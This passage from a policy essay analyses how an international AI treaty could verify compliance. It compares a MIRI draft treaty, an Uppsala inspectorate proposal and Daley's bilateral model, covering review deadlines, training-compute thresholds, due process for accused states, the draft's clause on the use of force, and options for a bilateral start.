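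A data centre might, for example, send all its monitoring reports through one machine that both sides can watch. The reports would have a fixed format, and the operator would receive an identical copy of each. The operator could then object to an extra field but could not secretly edit a report before it left.

Daley cautions that it "remains conjecture" whether this can work against a state adversary. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, which is far from protecting a whole treaty system. An unauthorised copy also leaves no entry in the official log. The inspected party would have to show that no such copy exists, which is as hard as showing that a country has no hidden data centre. No rule about official channels can stop a national intelligence agency from drawing conclusions from other sources.

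Some of the tools are now being tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo develops such equipment itself, so independent results of this kind are more persuasive than its general optimism. The attackers should try to extract secrets from the monitors as well as evade them.

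### What an accused party has to see

A party cannot answer a charge without knowing the evidence. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a scheme for financial checks in which the customer learns little more than whether a transaction can proceed, while the raw evidence and the investigators' reasoning stay restricted. That may be acceptable when a payment is delayed, since a full explanation could help a money launderer avoid detection next time, but it would be unfair to a government publicly found to have trained a forbidden model.

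European judges faced a similar conflict over terrorism sanctions. The EU froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a UN committee put him on its sanctions list in 2001. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour because the authorities had produced no evidence to support the allegations he denied. The court accepted that some evidence may have to stay secret and that giving the accused a summary may then be enough. But it said judges should consider whether secret evidence deserves less weight because the accused could not respond to it.

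British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the accused but generally cannot discuss that evidence with them. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that the accused must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

An AI treaty body could apply the same principle. Before making a finding, it should tell the accused which rule it allegedly broke, where and when, which measurements support the charge, how reviewers analysed them, and what evidence weighs against the charge. The body should not base a finding on intelligence if the supplier refuses to release even a usable summary. Some real violations would go unproven, but without this rule a government could secure a finding against its rival with evidence that nobody had been able to challenge. A clarification request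 does less harm than a finding, so at that stage the accused needs to see only the discrepancy it has to explain.

The accused may also have secrets to protect. If an alarm went off during a lawful but classified job, the best defence would be to show what the chips were doing. The operator could rerun the job on a computer that all parties trust, letting reviewers see only whether the rerun matched the recorded power use and whether the job involved training. Without such a computer, an innocent party may have to choose between revealing the secret and remaining under suspicion.

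## Designing the review procedure for an AI agreement

An accused party needs time to see the evidence and respond to it, but a large cluster of chips can exceed a limit on training computation in a day. Negotiators therefore have to decide which violations a review should interrupt and which the rules must prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten studied only the technical side of such agreements and left open who would run the controls, what would trigger a response and how states would settle disputes. Three proposals address some of these questions.

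### Three designs

Scher and colleagues, who work at the research institute MIRI, wrote a complete draft treaty to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on non-members, but would not have to enforce it on them directly.

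An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Below it, a technical body would keep a register of chips and coordinate inspections. The draft sets out these steps for a suspected violation:

- An information division collects declarations, whistleblowers' reports and whatever intelligence governments choose to share. The technical body passes everything it has to the United States and China, each of which runs its own separate verification effort.
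- A party that receives a question acknowledges it within 36 hours and provides clarification within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.
- The Council can approve a challenge inspection by consensus, and the host must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each party has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year.
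- If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the use of force.

Many of the draft's controls apply before any dispute. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Any training run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If the technical body cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off.

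Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose combining an inspectorate with a monitoring network whose alerts could trigger visits automatically. In the treaties they studied, inspectors from institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did, so they want continuous monitoring as the main layer and visits as a backstop. They also propose a clause protecting states' own satellites and sensors from interference. All ten such clauses in their database are in two-party treaties, so one in a multilateral AI treaty would be new.

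Daley's model in War on the Rocks is narrower. The United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance, and an undeclared run of that size would be a violation. A secretariat run by both countries would receive a few specified records, compare them with chip inventories and request access if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Daley uses the model to think through verification problems, not as a finished plan, so its gaps are easier to excuse than those in a treaty text.

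| Test | Draft treaty | Uppsala proposal | War on the Rocks model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Continuous monitoring of every declared site, which needs many inspectors | Remote network reduces the number of visits; size of staff left open | Few records, which a small staff could read |
| Speed | Deadlines for answers and access, but none for the Council | Automatic triggers, without deadlines | Records during training and a rapid challenge process, without deadlines |
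| Independence | Strong for the two powers, weak for everyone else | Strongest, with the organisation's own inspectors | Depends on both governments trusting a joint staff |
| Resistance to blocking | Either power can block an inspection of itself | No accuser needed, but no rule for a host that refuses entry | Agreed consequences help, but the secretariat can only request access |
| Revision | Emergency changes for 30 days, then Council consensus | Constant revision expected, but no procedure | Short cycles of joint testing, but no procedure for changing the rules |

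### Staff, vetoes and falling thresholds

The draft treaty would need far more inspectors than the OPCW, which has about 100. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Not all of these hold AI chips, but the draft also covers many smaller sites, so the lower figure is a reasonable starting point. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for shifts and leave. With one American and one Chinese inspector at each site, the total is:

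335 × 2 × 5 = 3,350 inspectors

At $150,000 each, the inspectors would cost about $500 million a year, roughly the price of 16,000 H100s. Governments could pay that, but finding so many qualified people would be difficult. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but too labour-intensive to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and power meters would therefore have to monitor sites for most of the day, and inspectors would check these devices and investigate what they recorded.

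A more serious weakness is that Council members can block decisions. The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China can stop a challenge inspection on its own territory or stop the Council from declaring a violation. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft makes no exception for an order to switch off chips, so either country could apparently veto the shutdown of one of its own data centres.

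Under the draft, neither power has to rely on the Council to judge the other. Each has its own intelligence services and receives all the technical body's data. A power that concludes the other is cheating can impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force without the Council's approval. Scher and colleagues argue that both countries would insist on verification based on their own analysis anyway.

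This explains well how Washington would learn that China was cheating, but not how inspectors would get into the building. It also gives the accuser little leverage beyond what it would have without a treaty. The approval rule for training runs is harder to abuse because a refusal under that rule stops the run rather than an inspection.

Smaller members, though, would have no independent body to turn to if both powers accused them. The Council appoints the technical body's head and can recall him or her, and other members have no right to the full data. The Uppsala inspectorate would serve these smaller members better.

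The rules will also need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, keeping the same ability out of reach after three years would require lowering the limit to:

10²⁴ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

The draft's research ban should slow this trend, though nobody knows by how much. A single advance can also have a large effect. The transformer, the design behind current language models, is thought to have cut the required computation about sevenfold.

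The head of the technical body can lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless every Council member approves it, so one member can restore the old limit by doing nothing. This procedure is still faster than some existing arrangements. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls, decides by consensus at annual meetings.

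### An undeclared cluster, from alert to decision

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and a satellite image shows large cooling units beside a 2,000-square-metre building that is not on the chip register. The units suggest a load of about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Analysts would first look for an innocent explanation. Cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power day and night, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines in the United States. Electricity records would confirm the high power use but not show what caused it. Sales records would help more, for example if a company with an office nearby had bought 9,000 AI chips and registered none of them.

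A member state then sends the host government a question. An undeclared cluster of this size is itself a violation, so reviewers don't have to prove that the chips trained anything.

If the answer is unconvincing after five days, the case goes to the Council. The United States and China can approve an inspection in any third country, which has no vote. If the building is in China or the United States, the host can refuse, leaving the accuser with only its own intelligence and means of pressure.

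Once the Council approves, inspectors get access within 24 hours. Searching vehicles would make it hard to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but it would not stop the host from sending a trained model over a network. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can send in 80 seconds. The inspection order should therefore also require the host to disconnect the building from outside networks.

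Inspectors count the chips, read their serial numbers and compare them with the sales records. The technical body can then report that the building contains an undeclared cluster, and the Council decides whether to require registration, closer monitoring or the surrender of the chips.

Clarification and access alone can take six days, even if the Council decides at once. On the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their peak FP8 speed, the time the cluster needs to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit is:

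10²⁴ / (10,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours

The draft lets a member skip the question and request an inspection immediately. But with 24 hours for access, inspectors would arrive before the run passed the limit only if the alert and the Council's decision both came within the first four hours.

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Computation possible in six days | Can a six-day review stop the run before the limit? |
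|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 51 times the limit | No |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 5 times the limit | No |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | About half the limit | Yes, if it begins within about 5 days of the start |
| 100 | 117 days | About 5% of the limit | Yes, if it begins within about 16 weeks |

The largest cluster that a review can stop in time depends on the limit L, the speed r of each chip and the total time T from the start of training until inspectors arrive:

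N = L / (r × T)

If someone notices the cluster as soon as it starts, inspectors arrive after six days, by which time about 1,950 chips could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If detection and the Council's deliberations add two weeks, about 585 chips would be enough. Satellites reliably find sites only from about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so any site small enough for inspectors to stop in time is too small for satellites to find reliably.

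At a higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 20-day procedure could stop a cluster of up to 585,000 H100-equivalents. Negotiators who choose a high limit can therefore allow time for careful review and questions, but if they choose a low one, they cannot expect any review to interrupt a large run.

### Which violations need prior controls

The fastest violation would probably happen at a declared site. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, normally used to answer customers' questions, could switch to training and pass the draft's limit in under three hours. The only protection is to make the switch difficult in advance. Slow links between groups of chips help somewhat. Inspectors can also require approval before each run, and the operator can keep chips off whenever monitoring fails. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable fallback, because an operator can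 cut power to a whole facility at a single point.

For hidden sites, the most useful control to have in place beforehand is tracking new chips from the factory. If the tracking works, a secret cluster can contain only chips made before the treaty, so reviewers are searching for a fixed stock of chips that age and break down.

Review is more useful against violations that continue for some time, such as a hidden stockpile, a small cluster that trains for months, or repeated smuggling. After a completed run, it can also lead to the removal of the chips that made the run possible. But nobody can reliably recall a model once its owner has made copies. As Daley writes, detection after training and copying "provides information, not a warning".

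The draft's timetable would also give reviewers many innocent cases. It gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but according to its appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 could take up to two years, so many honest governments would be in breach on day 121. The appendix also contains a better schedule, which starts with the largest clusters on the first day and reaches those above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100. The treaty should use that schedule for its legal deadlines.

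### The clause on force

Under Article XII of the draft, a member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. These actions can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres, and the target need not be a member. Except in an emergency, the acting state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must explain it publicly and stop when the threat ends. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

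Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence with or without such a clause. Including the clause makes the threat clearer to a potential violator and lets the treaty set conditions on the use of force. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes as precedents.

One objection is that the clause is too easy to trigger. The draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as aimed at superintelligence. A state could therefore invoke Article XII over a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, although it would still have to argue that force was proportionate. The state that acts also judges the evidence, and if it is on the Council, it can block a finding that it was wrong. A government as confident as the US government was about Iraq in 2003 would face no check until after the attack.

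The legal basis is doubtful too. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers extend that right to an imminent attack. But training a model is not an attack, and any harm from it might be years away or never come. Members can promise one another not to retaliate, but they cannot waive a non-member's rights.

Strikes could also harm many civilians. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that even when part of a data centre supports military action, an attacker must look for less damaging means and weigh the harm to civilians who depend on the rest. An accidental fire that destroyed a data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). After attacks on Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates this year, some banks there reported outages.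 *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, raises the question of whether staff at data centres used by the military could lose their legal protection from attack. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. This is more plausible for an isolated training site than for one that also processes a bank's payments.

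The precedents show that states use force against dangerous programmes, but not that force helps verification. Since the strikes on Iran, the IAEA has not been able to find the country's near-weapons-grade uranium. The clause could damage the review even if nobody used it, because the chip register would also be a list of targets, which would give governments more reason to leave sites off it. States will keep whatever right of self-defence they have under the Charter, so a treaty that depends on honest declarations is better without the clause.

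### A procedure that could work

Given these weaknesses, an AI treaty could instead combine the prior controls and deadlines from Scher's draft, the permanent inspectorate from Uppsala, and the narrow records and agreed consequences from Daley.

**Tiers and deadlines.** The deadline for each alert should depend on how quickly the suspected violation could become irreversible. Technical staff can estimate this from the number of chips, using the formula above, so governments don't have to argue about how serious each case is. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, three tiers would be enough:

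| Tier | Example | Time to answer | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A late inventory, or a small mismatch between sales records | 10 days | Work continues |
| Serious | Signs of an undeclared cluster of up to 1,000 H100-equivalents | 24 hours | The operator preserves all records; inspectors get access within another 24 hours |
| Urgent | Signs of a larger undeclared cluster, or of unapproved training at a declared site | 1 hour | The chips go off until inspectors have checked them |

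A shutdown before any finding is temporary and fairly cheap. If each chip earns $2 an hour, turning off 10,000 of them for a day costs $480,000. A shutdown can rest on weaker evidence than a public accusation, because the harm to an innocent operator is small compared with the harm from a missed violation. The treaty body should compensate the operator when the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Where hospitals or other essential services depend on the site, inspectors could slow the links between chips instead of cutting the power.

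At an undeclared site, the host government would have to order the shutdown, and it might refuse. The refusal should count as a separate breach, which reviewers can establish within hours by checking the site's electricity supply.

**Published error rates.** Daley uses Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show why publishing error rates matters. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. This was true, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Negotiators can make this tactic harder to use by agreeing in advance on what the system must achieve, such as a 90% chance of finding a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents within five days.

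The body could test itself against that target by having members secretly set up harmless clusters. If reviewers found eight out of ten in time, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The body should publish both the estimate and the range. Daley recommends that the funding for such tests be disclosed, that the tests be independently replicated, and that a trusted panel keep the most sensitive methods secret.

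**Findings and decisions.** Technical staff should be able to publish a finding that no government can veto. States would still decide how to respond, and a powerful state might block a joint penalty. But other governments could act on the finding themselves, for instance by stopping chip sales.

Stopping an inspection should require a three-quarters vote of the council, as it does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That rule cannot work in a council of two, where anything short of consensus lets one rival overrule the other. The draft treaty allows the council to expand, and the council should expand before the treaty takes effect. In a council of 15, the United States or China would need 12 votes to stop an inspection. Both accepted such a rule when they joined the Convention, although American law lets the president refuse an inspection.

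Penalties should rise in steps. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes compulsory correction and closer monitoring for a first breach. Daley suggests suspending reciprocal market access as a stronger measure. If the parties list the steps in the treaty, the council does not have to negotiate a new penalty during a crisis.

**Appeal.** The draft lets members complain about a misuse of force, but the complaint goes back to the Council. A separate panel of three, which the parties choose before any case arises, would be more credible. It could rule on a shutdown within 48 hours and on a finding within a month. The chips should stay off during an appeal so that a violator can't appeal just to finish its training run.

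**Staff and budget.** A one-hour deadline requires specialists on duty at all times. Keeping one expert each on chips, power and networks on duty around the clock takes about 15 people. Inspectors also need bases in several regions, since the draft would allow a declared site to be up to 12 hours from an international airport.

Under the draft, the Council's members pay for the technical body and decide how to divide the cost. Either the United States or China could therefore cripple it by refusing to agree on a budget, unless the previous year's budget continues automatically. The budget should also cover outside experts and compensation for mistaken shutdowns, so that a lack of money doesn't deter reviewers from ordering a shutdown.

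The training limit should fall on a fixed schedule unless the council votes to keep it. A member that wants a looser limit would then have to persuade the others, whereas under the draft it only has to withhold consent. The schedule could follow the technical body's published measurements of algorithmic progress, and the 30-day emergency power could cover sudden advances. But a lower limit gives reviewers less time, so the technical body should recalculate the deadlines whenever the limit changes.

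### The case for a bilateral or voluntary start

All this assumes a level of agreement that does not exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for their treaty at present. NIPP (2026), a publication of an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry over it as industrial competition for computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a treaty that tries to limit what AI can do, but weaker against one that counts chips and large training runs, because reviewers can measure these physical inputs.

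Past treaties offer some support for starting with two countries. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2, while automatic triggers and coverage of the weapon's life cycle each have a weight of 1.5. The independence of inspectors and provisions on national technical means have lower weights.

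| Agreement | Parties | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | United States and Soviet Union | 58.69 |
| New START | United States and Russia | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | United States and Soviet Union | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | Iran and six powers | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Many | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | Many | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Many | 13.82 |

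Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but danger alone does not explain the ranking, since the treaty on biological weapons, which are extremely dangerous, is near the bottom. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar means of carrying them out. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

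The scores are less decisive than they look. They give little weight to independent inspectors, which favours treaties in which two rivals inspect each other. They also measure only what a treaty provides for, so New START ranks second even though its inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed.

A bilateral agreement could begin with the exchange of warnings Daley describes, in which each country would tell the other about its large training runs in advance. Neither would have to limit its models. Daley thinks this is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that believes it is about to gain a decisive advantage has little reason to warn its rival, however good the verification is.

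Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after these steps.

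The main drawback is that other countries could continue without restrictions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After a joint halt without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Daley points out that even an exchange of warnings would need help from countries that host American or Chinese companies' chips.

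Voluntary arrangements are easier still to start, but companies can leave when the arrangements become inconvenient. They are most useful for testing equipment and procedures before governments commit. Scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. Daley proposes much shorter cycles for AI, beginning with national or unofficial exercises. The United States and China could each offer one commercial data centre for such an exercise and measure how long a joint team takes to notice an undeclared training run.
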